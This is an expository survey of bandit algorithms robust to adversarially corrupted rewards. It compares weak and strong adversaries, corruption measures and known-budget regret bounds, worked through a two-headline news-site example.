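# The price of an unknown corruption budget, and the trade-off between robustness and optimal regret in bandits

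## Bandits, regret and corrupted rewards

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner chooses one of K actions, called arms, in each of T rounds. It receives a reward from the chosen arm and never learns what the other arms would have given. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an American term for a slot machine. Thompson studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) recount in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. Websites now use bandit algorithms to choose advertisements and page layouts.

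Standard bandit algorithms assume that every reward they observe is genuine. This is risky on the internet, where bots fake clicks and competitors post fake reviews. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced a model in which an adversary may falsify rewards up to some total amount, called the corruption budget. An algorithm could allow for the corruption if it were given the budget, but the budget is usually unknown. Later work based on this model studies how much additional regret results from not knowing it.

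### Two headlines

The following example, adapted from a running example in Slivkins (2019), *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates the terms. A news site has two headlines for one story and a million visitors, so there are K = 2 arms and the horizon T is 1,000,000. Headline A gets a click from 60% of the people who see it and headline B from 50%. (Real click rates are far lower, but these keep the arithmetic easy.) A click gives a reward of 1 and no click gives 0, so the mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, and the gap Δ between them is 0.1. The bandit is stochastic, which means that each reward is drawn independently from a fixed distribution for its arm. The site does not know either mean.

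Regret measures how much the site loses by having to find out. If μ* is the best mean and μ(aₜ) is the mean of the arm that the learner plays in round t, then

R(T) = μ*·T − Σₜ μ(aₜ).

Regret also equals the number of times the learner played each inferior arm multiplied by that arm's gap, summed over the inferior arms. Each showing of headline B loses 0.1 of a click on average. A site that tossed a coin for each visitor would show B about 500,000 times and have a regret of 50,000.

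This definition uses mean rewards and leaves out chance variation, so some authors call it pseudo-regret. A stricter definition compares the learner with whichever arm had the highest total reward in the actual run. Suppose both headlines had a click rate of 60%. The pseudo-regret would be zero whichever headlines the site showed. Yet over a million visitors, the two click totals would typically differ by several hundred by chance, and the stricter regret counts the clicks the site missed by not always showing the luckier headline. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that these fluctuations are of order √T, so in general no bound on the expected stricter regret can beat √T, while pseudo-regret can grow as slowly as log T. Lykouris and colleagues note that pseudo-regret can hide large losses in some runs behind lucky gains in others, and they prove their main result for the stricter regret,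 with high probability. The difference matters for a few later results; elsewhere, "regret" means pseudo-regret.

### Elimination and optimism

The simplest reasonable plan is to show each headline N times, then stay with the one that has the better average. If N is small, the site may pick the wrong headline, and if N is large, it shows the worse headline to too many visitors. Slivkins shows that the best choice of N gives a regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms. Better algorithms use the results so far to decide when to stop exploring, which reduces the order to √T. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

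What makes this possible is a confidence radius. After n plays of an arm, the average reward lies within

r = √(2 log T / n)

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴. This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent bounded draws strays from its expectation. The average plus r is the arm's upper confidence bound, and the average minus r its lower one.

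In arm elimination, the learner plays all remaining arms in turn and permanently drops an arm as soon as its upper bound falls below another arm's lower bound. Slivkins calls this algorithm Successive Elimination, and Lykouris and colleagues call it Active Arm Elimination. In the example, the intervals separate when r has shrunk to about 0.05, half the gap, which happens after the site has shown each headline roughly 11,000 times. From then on the site shows only A, and its regret stops growing at around 1,100.

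UCB1 never drops anything. It tries each arm once and afterwards always plays the arm with the largest index

average reward of arm a so far + √(2 ln t / nₜ(a)),

where t is the current round and nₜ(a) is the number of times the learner has played a. An arm can have a high index because it has paid well or because the learner has hardly tried it, and both are reasons to play it. The general principle is optimism in the face of uncertainty: treat each arm as being as good as the data still permit, then choose the best on that reading.

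The argument that UCB1 works is short, and much of the later work on corruption repairs it. Suppose the confidence intervals hold and the site shows headline B. Then B's index was at least as high as A's, and A's index is at least A's true mean, 0.6. B's index is at most its own true mean plus twice its radius, 0.5 + 2r. So 2r must be at least 0.1, which is possible only while B has been shown fewer than 8 ln T / Δ² times, about 11,000. Multiplying by the gap gives a regret of at most about 8 ln T / Δ, or 1,100 again. The proof in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, which also accounts for the rare rounds in which an interval fails, adds only 2 to this bound.

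Elimination never returns to a rejected arm, while UCB1 tries it again at longer and longer intervals, because the arm's confidence radius grows slowly with ln t while it goes unplayed. Both algorithms assume that each arm's average is computed from uncorrupted rewards.

### The clean benchmarks

Clean regret is the regret that an algorithm guarantees when nobody tampers with the rewards. Theory offers two yardsticks for it.

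The first bound is gap-dependent. Both algorithms play an inferior arm at most on the order of log T / Δ² times, so each such arm contributes regret of at most order log T / Δ. This bound is very good when the arms differ clearly. With a gap of 0.1, ten times as many visitors would add only about 23 to ln T / Δ. The bound is worthless when the gap is tiny. At Δ = 0.001, ln T / Δ is nearly 14,000, although a site that showed every visitor the wrong headline would lose only 1,000.

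The second yardstick, √(KT), is gap-independent, meaning that it holds whatever the gaps are. Slivkins derives it from the first, up to a logarithmic factor, by splitting the arms at a threshold ε. Arms within ε of the best add at most εT to the regret in total, however often the learner plays them. The other arms together add at most on the order of K log T / ε. These two bounds are equal when ε = √(K log T / T), and their sum is then of order √(KT log T). The MOSS algorithm, a modification of UCB, removes the logarithm. In the two-headline example, √(KT) is about 1,400.

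Neither order can be improved. The proof for √(KT) uses a family of problems in which one arm has mean (1 + ε)/2 and the rest have mean 1/2. Telling the good arm from an ordinary one takes on the order of 1/ε² plays, so finding the good arm incurs regret of about K/ε. Setting ε near √(K/T) makes this regret about √(KT). The hardest gap for a given horizon is therefore one that the learner can only just detect by the end, here about 0.0014.

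Lai and Robbins (1985) proved the lower bound for the logarithmic rate. It applies to any algorithm whose number of plays of inferior arms grows more slowly than every positive power of T, on every problem. When rewards are 0 or 1, such an algorithm must in the long run play each inferior arm at least ln T / kl(μ, μ*) times, where kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data from two distributions can be told apart. For click rates of 0.5 and 0.6 the divergence is about 0.0204, so with a million visitors the formula gives about 680 showings of headline B and a regret of 68. The bound is asymptotic, so these figures are only indicative, but at that rate a near-optimal algorithm shows B to less than 0.1% of visitors and must judge it from those showings alone.

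### Linear bandits

So far, the learner has had to learn about each arm separately. In a linear bandit, each action is a vector a of d known features, and its mean reward is the inner product ⟨θ, a⟩, where θ is a parameter vector the learner does not know. All actions share the same θ, so a reward from one gives information about the others. For example, with d = 2 and actions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), a learner that has measured mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 for the first two can calculate that the third has mean reward 0.77 without playing it. The action set can be infinite, since there are still only d numbers to estimate. Elimination and optimism both still work, with a confidence region for θ replacing the separate interval for each arm.

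Without corruption, the benchmark regret is of order d√T. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008) proved in *Linearly Parameterized Bandits* that regret of this order is both achievable and unavoidable when the actions form the unit sphere. For ellipsoids, Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2025) proved in *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* upper and lower bounds with the same dependence on d and T. These bounds match up to a constant and avoid the extra logarithmic factors of earlier algorithms. The lower bound uses 2^d candidate parameters that differ only in the signs of d coordinates. The learner has to determine every sign, and can't determine many of them with little regret by playing in a single direction.

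With a finite list of n actions that may change from round to round, the rate falls to about √(dT log n), up to logarithms of T, according to *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019). This is consistent with the two rates already given. If n is exponential in d, log n is comparable to d and the rate is again d√T. In an ordinary K-armed bandit, the actions are K perpendicular unit vectors, so d = K and the formula exceeds √(KT) only by logarithms. Comparing √(KT) with d√T can easily mislead if one ignores how many actions the linear problem has.

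### The corruption budget

Now let an adversary interfere. In each round the arms produce honest rewards as before, the adversary changes some of them, and the learner receives only the changed version for the arm it played. The corruption budget C is the total size of the changes over all T rounds. On the news site, a bot that takes the place of a reader who would have clicked, and does not click, turns a 1 into a 0 and uses up one unit. A budget of 100 is 100 hidden clicks among a million visitors. The adversary can spend them all in the first minutes or spread them out, and the learner is not told which rewards are false. (Papers differ on whether changes to unplayed arms count towards C, and on whether the adversary sees the learner's choice before it acts.)

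*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) studies linear bandits in which the reward is ⟨θ, a⟩ plus noise plus corruption. Regret in this setting can be defined with or without the corrupted part of the reward. Including it might make sense when, for example, a fake click on a paid advertisement still earns the site money. The two definitions differ by at most a constant times C, which makes little difference when the regret bounds already contain a term of that size, as the paper's do.

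A learner that knows C is given an upper bound on the total corruption before the first round. It is not told when the corruption will come or which arm it will hit, but it can use the bound to judge how far an average might be off. A hundred hidden clicks can shift an average over n showings by at most 100/n. This is 0.1 after 1,000 showings, as large as the gap between the headlines, but negligible after 100,000. A learner that knows C = 100 can therefore wait for more showings before choosing between the headlines. The bound must be reasonably tight to be useful. C = T is always valid because rewards lie between 0 and 1, but a learner that relied on it could never trust any average.

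When the corruption budget C is unknown, a single algorithm must work for every value of C, whereas a known budget allows a different algorithm for each value. The single algorithm's guarantee depends on how much corruption actually occurred. Lykouris and colleagues call such an algorithm agnostic to the corruption. In the elimination algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues, the two cases differ in only one line. The known-budget version widens its confidence bounds according to C, while the unknown-budget version uses a schedule of guesses in place of C.

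The price of an unknown corruption budget C is the extra regret a learner must accept beyond what is achievable when it knows C. In the linear setting of Bogunovic and colleagues, corruption adds a regret term proportional to C when the learner knows C, and a further term of order C² when it does not. A budget of 1,000 is modest over a million rounds, but its square equals the number of rounds. The first questions are whether this extra regret arises in general, and whether it comes from the linear structure or from what the adversary can see.

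The other question is how much extra regret a learner must accept on uncorrupted data in order to tolerate a given amount of corruption. It arises for any learner that must do well without knowing whether there is an adversary. To keep regret low on uncorrupted data, the learner must judge which arms are inferior after very few plays, so an adversary can mislead it by corrupting only a few observations. Exploring more protects the learner but increases its regret when the data is uncorrupted.

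## Whether the adversary sees the action first

For each choice, a randomised learner fixes a probability for every arm, then draws an arm. An adversary may act between these steps or after both, and much of what follows depends on which.

In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the adversary acts between them. Each round runs as follows:

1. The learner fixes a probability for each arm.
2. Every arm produces an honest reward.
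3. The adversary, who knows these rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds, replaces any of the rewards it likes.
4. The learner draws an arm and receives that arm's reward as it now stands.

This is the weak adversary. It is weak only by comparison, since it can react to everything except the outcome of the current draw.

The strong adversary sees both the learner's action and the reward the environment generates for it before deciding how much to add to or subtract from that reward. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses this version for linear bandits whose available actions change from round to round.

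### Two ways to count corruption

Each order of moves goes with its own way of counting. Let εₜ(a) be the change that the adversary makes, or would make, to the reward of action a in round t, and let aₜ be the action the learner plays. The played-arm measure is

C = Σₜ |εₜ(aₜ)|,

and the worst-arm measure is

C∞ = Σₜ maxₐ |εₜ(a)|.

The played-arm measure applies to the strong adversary, who needs to change only the reward of the arm played. The worst-arm measure applies to the weak adversary and counts the largest change to any arm in each round, whether or not the learner plays that arm.

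The change to the played arm is never more than the largest change to any arm, so C ≤ C∞, as He and colleagues point out. An upper bound on regret that grows with C therefore still holds when C is replaced by C∞. Conversely, a strong adversary can do any damage that a weak one could with the same budget.

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* that the order of moves and the choice of corruption measure describe the same difference. In the first description, the adversary chooses a single amount of corruption per round, either before or after it sees the action. In the second, the adversary always moves before the action is drawn, and only the corruption measure varies.

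The strong adversary, which sees the action first, makes the change ε(H, a) after history H and action a. It could instead compute this change for every action before the draw, as a plan εₜ(a) = ε(H, a). When the learner draws aₜ, the plan produces the same change the strong adversary would have made, and the played-arm measure counts only that change. Conversely, an adversary with a plan could wait for the action and then make the change planned for it. Seeing the action therefore gives an adversary exactly the same power as planning in advance with only the played arm's change counted.

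A weak adversary must choose a bound εₜ before it sees the action, and its corruption εₜ(a) must satisfy |εₜ(a)| ≤ εₜ for every action a. The smallest such bound is maxₐ |εₜ(a)|, and the sum of these maxima over all rounds is C∞.

Liu and colleagues define corruption as a change to the expected reward. If the adversary also sees the random part of the reward, the plan needs an entry for each combination of action and reward, but the reasoning is the same.

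The equivalence helps to classify real attacks. A bot that visits the news site can be treated as a weak adversary if the attacker is limited to 100 visits and can't control which headline each one shows, even though the bot sees the headline before it decides whether to click. Its instructions (ignore headline A, click on headline B) are a plan with an entry for each arm, and every visit uses up part of the attacker's budget whichever headline appears. Each visit adds at most 1 to C∞, so C∞ is at most 100 and a guarantee against weak adversaries applies. By contrast, malware on genuine readers' computers that blocks clicks only when headline A appears can do nothing for thousands of visits without using any of its budget, and only the played-arm measure reflects how much it uses. The site needs to know whether rounds in which the targeted arm isn't played count against the attacker's budget.

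### What randomisation protects

Suppose one arm's true reward is always 1 and another's is always 0. The learner's estimate of the good arm has become low, so it plays that arm with probability 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds, or about 100 times. An adversary wants to hide the good arm by making each of those plays return 0.

If the learner draws the good arm in about 100 of 10,000 rounds, a strong adversary can wait for those draws and change each reward from 1 to 0, using about 100 units of corruption. A weak adversary doesn't know which rounds these will be, so to show the learner the same false data, it has to set the good arm's reward to 0 in all 10,000 rounds, using 10,000 units.

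If each adversary has only 100 units, the strong one can still lower the good arm's average from 1 to 0. The weak one can corrupt 100 rounds, but the learner will play the good arm in only about one of them, so the average stays near 0.99.

In general, let the learner play an arm with probability q in each of N rounds, so that it collects about qN observations. If a weak adversary makes changes totalling C∞ to that arm's rewards, about qC∞ of this reaches the learner, and the average moves by

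qC∞ / qN = C∞/N.

An adversary with budget C that must act before seeing the learner's action can move an arm's average reward by C/N over N rounds, however rarely the learner plays that arm. A strong adversary, which sees the action first, can move it by C/(qN), where q is the probability that the learner plays the arm. This is 100 times as much in the example, but only twice as much for an arm that the learner plays half the time. Hiding the action through randomisation is most useful for the arms with the fewest observations, which would otherwise be the easiest to attack.

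Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, prove that over a block of N rounds with fixed probabilities, an arm's estimated mean differs from its true mean, with high probability, by at most 2C∞/N plus ordinary sampling error, where C∞ counts only the corruption in that block. The proof requires the adversary to fix its change cₜ before the draw. The draw is then independent of cₜ, so if the arm is drawn with probability q, the expected corruption to reach the learner in that round is q·cₜ. A concentration inequality shows that the total is rarely far from its expectation. A strong adversary breaks this independence because it sees the draw first and can set cₜ to zero whenever the learner draws a different arm.

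Lykouris and colleagues rely on the same dilution. They run several copies of an elimination algorithm side by side, and a copy that the learner consults with probability p receives, on average, only a fraction p of the corruption. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which is about the strong adversary, rules out both earlier methods because they rely on this dilution.

The lower-bound proof in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* uses an attack much like the one above. The good arm gives a reward of ε, the others give 0, and the adversary changes the reward to 0 each time the learner plays the good arm. With a budget of C, the adversary can make the good arm look like the others for C/ε plays of that arm, however many rounds the learner takes to make them.

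### Why a deterministic learner loses the protection

A deterministic algorithm computes its next action from past actions and rewards. A weak adversary that knows the algorithm can do the same computation, so it knows the action before the learner plays it. UCB1 and arm elimination are both deterministic in their usual form.

Suppose the learner in the example played the good arm in every hundredth round instead of at random. It would still play that arm 100 times, but the weak adversary would now corrupt only rounds 100, 200, 300 and so on. Hiding the arm would then take 100 units of corruption under either measure.

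Liu and colleagues turn this into a general proof for linear bandits. Against a deterministic algorithm, a weak adversary can copy any strong adversary's attack by predicting aₜ, making the same change to its reward, and leaving every other action's reward alone. The largest change in the round is then the change to the played action's reward, so C∞ = C, and every lower bound for the strong adversary also holds for the weak one. Deterministic algorithms therefore cannot match the √d improvement in dimension dependence that randomised algorithms achieve against a weak adversary.

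Some earlier elimination algorithms for linear bandits calculate how many times to play each action during a phase. If those plays run in a fixed order, the algorithm is deterministic and the adversary can predict it. Liu and colleagues' algorithm instead treats each action's share of the plays as a probability and draws an action at random in every round. The randomness makes little difference on clean data, but the proof of robustness against a weak adversary depends on it.

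Randomisation does not help against a strong adversary, who sees the learner's action before choosing the corruption. A learner that knows the corruption budget C can still compensate by exploring for longer, but an impossibility theorem discussed below limits what a learner can achieve without knowing C.

### True rewards and corrupted rewards

Papers also differ on which rewards count towards regret. The definition given earlier uses the true means, as do Gupta and colleagues and He and colleagues. Lykouris and colleagues instead use the rewards after the adversary has changed them.

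The two versions of regret differ by at most a constant times the budget, and the constant depends on the adversary. In each round, a weak adversary can move the rewards of the best arm and the played arm by at most maxₐ |εₜ(a)| each, so it can change the difference between them by at most twice that. Over all rounds, the two versions of regret therefore differ by at most 2C∞. A strong adversary changes only the played arm's reward, so the two versions differ by at most C.

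The difference matters a great deal for a bound that grows more slowly than the budget. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, studies the expert problem, in which the learner sees the losses of all N actions after each choice. Measured on corrupted losses, the regret is of order

log N / Δ + √(C∞ log N / Δ).

Bandit algorithms have similar bounds. The bound for Tsallis-INF has log T in place of log N and sums over the inferior arms. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022) has a bound of the same form. If the regret bound without corruption is R, the bound with corruption is R + √(C∞R), up to constants.

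On the news site, log T / Δ is about 138. With a corruption budget of 10,000, the square-root term is about 1,175, so the Tsallis-INF bound is roughly 1,300, ignoring constants. This is far smaller than the corruption, but converting the bound to true rewards can add as much as 20,000, which eliminates the advantage of the square root.

Gupta and colleagues give a simple example in which true-reward regret must be of order C∞, so a sharper proof could not remove this dependence. One arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. In each of the first 2,000 rounds, the adversary tosses a coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads, so the expected corruption is 1,000 units. During these rounds each arm appears to pay 1 half the time, and the learner cannot tell them apart. If either arm is equally likely to be the good one, the learner plays the wrong arm in about 1,000 rounds on average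 and loses about 1,000 in true reward, even if it knows the budget in advance.

On corrupted rewards, the same learner has zero expected regret over those rounds, because both arms yield 1 equally often. Its gains in the swapped rounds, where the inferior arm yields 1, offset its losses in the uncorrupted rounds. Gupta and colleagues use this to explain why Exp3, an algorithm designed for arbitrary rewards, can guarantee regret of order √T on corrupted rewards at any level of corruption. No algorithm can guarantee regret of that order on true rewards once the budget is much larger than √T.

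The appropriate version of regret depends on what the corruption does. Ito suggests using corrupted losses when the experts' predictions are corrupted, because the changed predictions then affect what the learner actually suffers, and true losses when only the learner's observations are wrong. For click fraud and fake reviews, Gupta and colleagues prefer to exclude corrupted rewards, because the site wants to serve its genuine users. They also consider a version of regret that counts only the uncorrupted rounds, and in the same example it must grow linearly with the budget.

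### Translating the terms

The literature has no settled names for the two adversaries. The word "corruption" and the symbol C each refer to the weak adversary in some papers and the strong one in others. The table shows which terms and symbols are equivalent.

| Work | Weak adversary | Strong adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues; Gupta and colleagues | "corruption", C | not the main subject |
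| Ito | "oblivious" corruption | "targeted" corruption |
| He and colleagues | C′ | "corruption", C |
| *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* | "corruption", "medium" adversary, C′ | "attack", "strong" adversary, C |
| Liu and colleagues | "weak" corruption, C∞ | "strong" corruption, C |

"Oblivious" is the most misleading of these terms, because elsewhere in online learning it usually describes an adversary that fixes all its moves before the first round. In Ito's model, the adversary sees the learner's current probabilities.

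Some papers use neither measure. Work on misspecified models, in which the rewards are only approximately linear, often multiplies the largest single deviation by T. Other papers use √(T Σₜ εₜ(aₜ)²). Suppose an adversary's only corruption in 10,000 rounds is to change one played reward by 1. Both C and C∞ are 1, but the square-root measure is 100 and the misspecification measure is 10,000. Still other papers count corrupted rounds and ignore the size of the changes, including *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026), which is about inferring an agent's objective from its choices. A regret bound linear in one of these quantities can therefore be much weaker than one linear in C, even if the two formulas look the same.

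## What a learner can do when it knows the budget

The baseline for the price of an unknown budget is the regret a learner can guarantee when it knows C in advance. In a finite-armed bandit, a small change to the confidence interval is enough to achieve this regret. In a linear bandit, the obvious version of this change multiplies the clean regret by C, so the learner needs a more careful one.

### The widened interval

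As the example of the hidden clicks showed, corruption can move an average over n plays by at most C/n. Adding this to the usual allowance for chance gives a radius of

√(log(1/δ)/n) + C/n,

where δ is, up to constants, the probability that the interval misses the true mean. Lykouris and colleagues proposed this radius for arm elimination. It is valid against both adversaries, since the argument does not depend on what the adversary sees, and the learner does not have to randomise.

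Quadrupling the number of plays halves the chance term but cuts the corruption term to a quarter. The two terms are equal at n = C²/log(1/δ). On the news site, with the earlier chance term √(2 log T / n), they are equal after about 360 showings of a headline if C = 100, and after about 36,000 if C = 1,000. Beyond that point, chance is the larger source of error, even if the adversary uses its whole budget on that headline.

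### Elimination with a wide radius

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* calls arm elimination with this radius SE-WR, for successive elimination with wide radius. The rule for dropping an arm is unchanged. As long as each confidence interval contains its arm's true mean, the best arm survives, because its upper bound is at least μ* and no other arm's lower bound exceeds that arm's own mean, which is at most μ*.

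The cost lies in how long the inferior arms last. In the worst case the two averages each err by a full radius, both in the inferior arm's favour, so the learner is certain to drop an arm with gap Δ only once the radius is below Δ/4. The proof allows Δ/8 for each term. The chance term falls to Δ/8 after 64 log(1/δ)/Δ² plays and the corruption term after 8C/Δ plays, so the sum of these two numbers is enough. (The lemma as printed has constants of 36 and 6, but its proof uses 64 and 8.)

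Each of those plays loses Δ. An inferior arm therefore contributes at most 64 log(1/δ)/Δ + 8C to the regret, and the gap has cancelled out of the corruption term. With δ a small power of 1/T, the total over all arms is of order

Σ log T / Δ + KC.

Lykouris and colleagues had obtained a corruption term of C/Δ for each arm, which is ten times larger when the gap Δ is 0.1. They analysed essentially the same algorithm, so the improvement comes from the analysis alone.

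Allowing for a larger corruption budget increases the learner's regret even if no one attacks. Suppose nobody attacks the news site. Plain elimination drops headline B after about 11,000 showings, with a regret of about 1,100 clicks. If the site allows for C = 100, it needs about 14,800 showings and its regret is about 1,480 clicks. If it allows for C = 1,000, it needs about 41,400 showings and its regret is about 4,140 clicks.

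The factor K arises because the learner must play every inferior arm 8C/Δ times. A strong adversary could use the whole budget on any one of them, and the learner can't tell which. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* also proves a lower bound of order KC, so no algorithm avoids this factor against a strong adversary.

A weak adversary is easier to resist. In the randomised elimination of Gupta and colleagues, corruption moves an arm's estimate by only about C∞/N over an epoch of N rounds. The learner can protect all its estimates by lengthening the epoch and filling the extra rounds with the arm that did best in the previous epoch, so it plays the inferior arms no more often. To estimate the arms' means to within x, the epoch must last about C∞/x rounds. The previous winner's gap is at most about x, so the extra rounds add about C∞ to the regret. The total regret is of order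 C∞ + Σ 1/Δ, up to logarithms, with no factor K on the corruption. Even when the learner knows the budget, an adversary that sees the action first can make the corruption term K times larger.

The threshold argument used earlier for clean regret turns the SE-WR bound into a gap-independent one of order √(KT log T) + KC. A variant called SE-WR-Stop achieves a bound of this form and also a second bound, of order √(KTC) up to logarithms. When the budget is known and at least 1, the second bound offers no real advantage, because it is at least as large as KC when KC ≤ T and is useless when KC > T, since it then exceeds T.

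### Why ordinary regression multiplies the regret by C

OFUL, the standard optimistic algorithm for linear bandits, estimates θ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty λ‖θ‖² to keep the solution stable. Its record of where it has looked is the matrix

Σ = λI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where xᵢ is the action it played in round i. The exploration bonus of an action x is ‖x‖_Σ⁻¹ = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), which is large for directions the learner has rarely tried. When the actions are perpendicular unit vectors, as in an ordinary bandit, the bonus of an arm with n plays is about 1/√n. OFUL estimates the reward of each action to within β times its bonus, and the regret of a round is at most 2β times the bonus of the action played. Over T rounds the bonuses add up to about √(dT). Without corruption β is about √d, and the product is the familiar d√T.

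Corruption cᵢ in round i adds an error to the regression, and β must cover its size. He and colleagues set out the usual bound:

‖Σᵢ xᵢcᵢ‖_Σ⁻¹ ≤ Σᵢ |cᵢ| · ‖xᵢ‖_Σ⁻¹ ≤ constant × C.

The last step covers the case where every corrupted action had the largest possible bonus. A learner that relies on this bound must raise β from √d to about √d + C. Because β multiplies the bonuses in every round, this adds a term of order C√(dT) to the regret.

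For perpendicular actions, the error in one arm's average is at most C/n, but a radius of β times the bonus allows for C/√n. On the news site with C = 100, an allowance of C/n falls to half the gap after 2,000 showings, while an allowance of C/√n takes four million, more than the site's number of visitors. The widened algorithm therefore explores too much even on clean data, so the product is a real loss and not only a weakness in the proof.

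*Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) took this route as a first step for problems in which the available actions change from round to round. Its known-budget algorithm weights each observation by its noise variance and adds C∞√d to the radius. The algorithm's worst-case regret is of order C∞d√T. The bound is smaller when the rewards have low variance, but it still has the budget as a factor. With a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, the worst-case bound is useless in any dimension.

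Leaving the ellipsoid at its ordinary size does not help. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026), which treats systematic errors in human feedback as corruption, states that OFUL with unweighted regression and no allowance for corruption can suffer regret of order min(C√T, T). The learner therefore needs a better bound on the corruption error, and there are two ways to get one.

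### Planning the plays in advance

The corruption error is large only when a corrupted observation had a large bonus. Bogunovic and colleagues prevent this by deciding, before each epoch, how often to play each action. Their Robust Phased Elimination works for a fixed, finite set of actions, and epoch by epoch it proceeds as follows:

1. Compute an experimental design, which is a set of proportions ζ(a) for the remaining actions, chosen so that the regression will estimate all of them about equally well. At most m₀ actions have a positive proportion, where m₀ is of order d up to a double logarithm.
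2. Play each of these actions about m·ζ(a) times, but never fewer than m/m₀ times. The number m sets the scale of the epoch and doubles each time.
3. Estimate θ from this epoch's rewards alone, so that corruption in earlier epochs has no effect on the new estimate.
4. Drop every action whose estimated reward is below the best estimate by more than a threshold with one term for chance and one for corruption.

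The minimum number of plays in step 2 provides most of the protection against the adversary. Without it, a design might give an action so small a proportion that the learner would play it only once, and a single false reward would then replace its average. With at least m/m₀ plays, the full budget can move an action's average by at most Cm₀/m. The extra plays don't lengthen an epoch much, since it still lasts at most 4m rounds. The protection must come from how often the learner plays each action, although Bogunovic and colleagues also credit averaging each action's rewards before the regression. Averaging and then weighting by the number of plays gives exactly the ordinary least-squares estimate.

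After the regression, the corruption error for any remaining action is of order d^(3/2)C/m. It falls in proportion to the number of rounds, like the C/n of a single arm, and not to its square root. An action that survives one epoch can therefore lose about d^(3/2)C/m per round in the next, plus the usual allowance for chance. Over an epoch of order m rounds the corruption part comes to d^(3/2)C, whatever the value of m. There are at most log₂ T epochs, so with K actions the regret is of order

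√(dT log K) + d^(3/2) C log T.

The bound no longer multiplies the corruption by √T, but the constants in the proof are very large. For d = 2 and a million rounds, the corruption term is about 360,000 per unit of corruption. The theorem establishes the rate, but the bound is too large to be useful for a problem the size of the news site.

### Weighting the observations

The design requires the learner to play the same actions many times, and it can't do this if the actions on offer change with every visitor. He and colleagues leave the choice of actions to optimism and change the regression instead. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL (confidence-weighted OFUL), gives the observation from round i the weight

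wᵢ = min(1, α / ‖xᵢ‖_Σ⁻¹),

where Σ now also uses the weights. An observation counts in full if the learner already knew that direction well. If the bonus was above the threshold α, the observation counts for less, in inverse proportion to the bonus.

The bound on the corruption error now takes one line:

‖Σᵢ wᵢxᵢcᵢ‖_Σ⁻¹ ≤ Σᵢ |cᵢ| · wᵢ‖xᵢ‖_Σ⁻¹ ≤ α Σᵢ |cᵢ| ≤ Cα.

The weight keeps wᵢ‖xᵢ‖_Σ⁻¹ at or below α when the learner plays the action, and the norm can only shrink as later observations enlarge Σ. Each unit of corruption therefore adds at most α to the error, even when a strong adversary chooses the timing. He and colleagues set α = √d/C, up to constants. The total corruption error is then at most √d, about the same as the error from random noise, so β stays at order √d.

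Throwing away information has its own cost, since the bonuses fall more slowly. In rounds with full weight they still add up to at most about √(dT), which gives the clean regret of d√T. In the other rounds the definition of the weight lets He and colleagues rewrite the bonus as wᵢ‖xᵢ‖²_Σ⁻¹/α. The sum of wᵢ‖xᵢ‖²_Σ⁻¹ is at most of order d, up to a logarithm, by a standard lemma. The bonuses in these rounds therefore total about d/α = √d·C, and multiplying by β gives dC. The whole regret is of order

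d√T + dC,

up to logarithms. If the smallest gap Δ is positive in every round, they also prove a gap-dependent bound of order d²/Δ + dC.

When the actions are perpendicular, we can calculate how the weights affect a single arm. If the arm's observations have total weight W, its bonus is about 1/√W and its next observation gets weight α√W, so W grows to about (αn/2)² over the arm's first n plays. The arm's confidence radius, √d/√W, is then about 2C/n. The weighting therefore gives the same widened interval as in the finite-armed case, up to a factor of two, without counting plays of individual arms. After roughly 2C²/d plays, or about 10,000 for C = 100 and d = 2, the weights reach 1 and the radius shrinks at the ordinary rate.

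CW-OFUL has a smaller corruption term than Robust Phased Elimination, by a factor of √d, and it handles infinite and changing action sets. When the actions are fixed and few, though, the clean term √(dT log K) of the elimination algorithm is the smaller one. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that a strong adversary can force regret of order dC even on a learner that knows C, so CW-OFUL's corruption term is the best possible up to logarithms. (Against a weak adversary, randomisation can save a further factor of √d.)

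| Algorithm | Actions | Adversary | Regret with a known budget, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-WR | K arms | strong | Σ 1/Δ + KC |
| Elimination with longer epochs (Gupta and colleagues) | K arms | weak | Σ 1/Δ + C∞ |
| Robust weighted OFUL (Zhao and colleagues) | linear, changing | weak | dC∞√T |
| Robust Phased Elimination | linear, fixed and finite | strong | √(dT) + d^(3/2)C |
| CW-OFUL | linear, changing | strong | d√T + dC |

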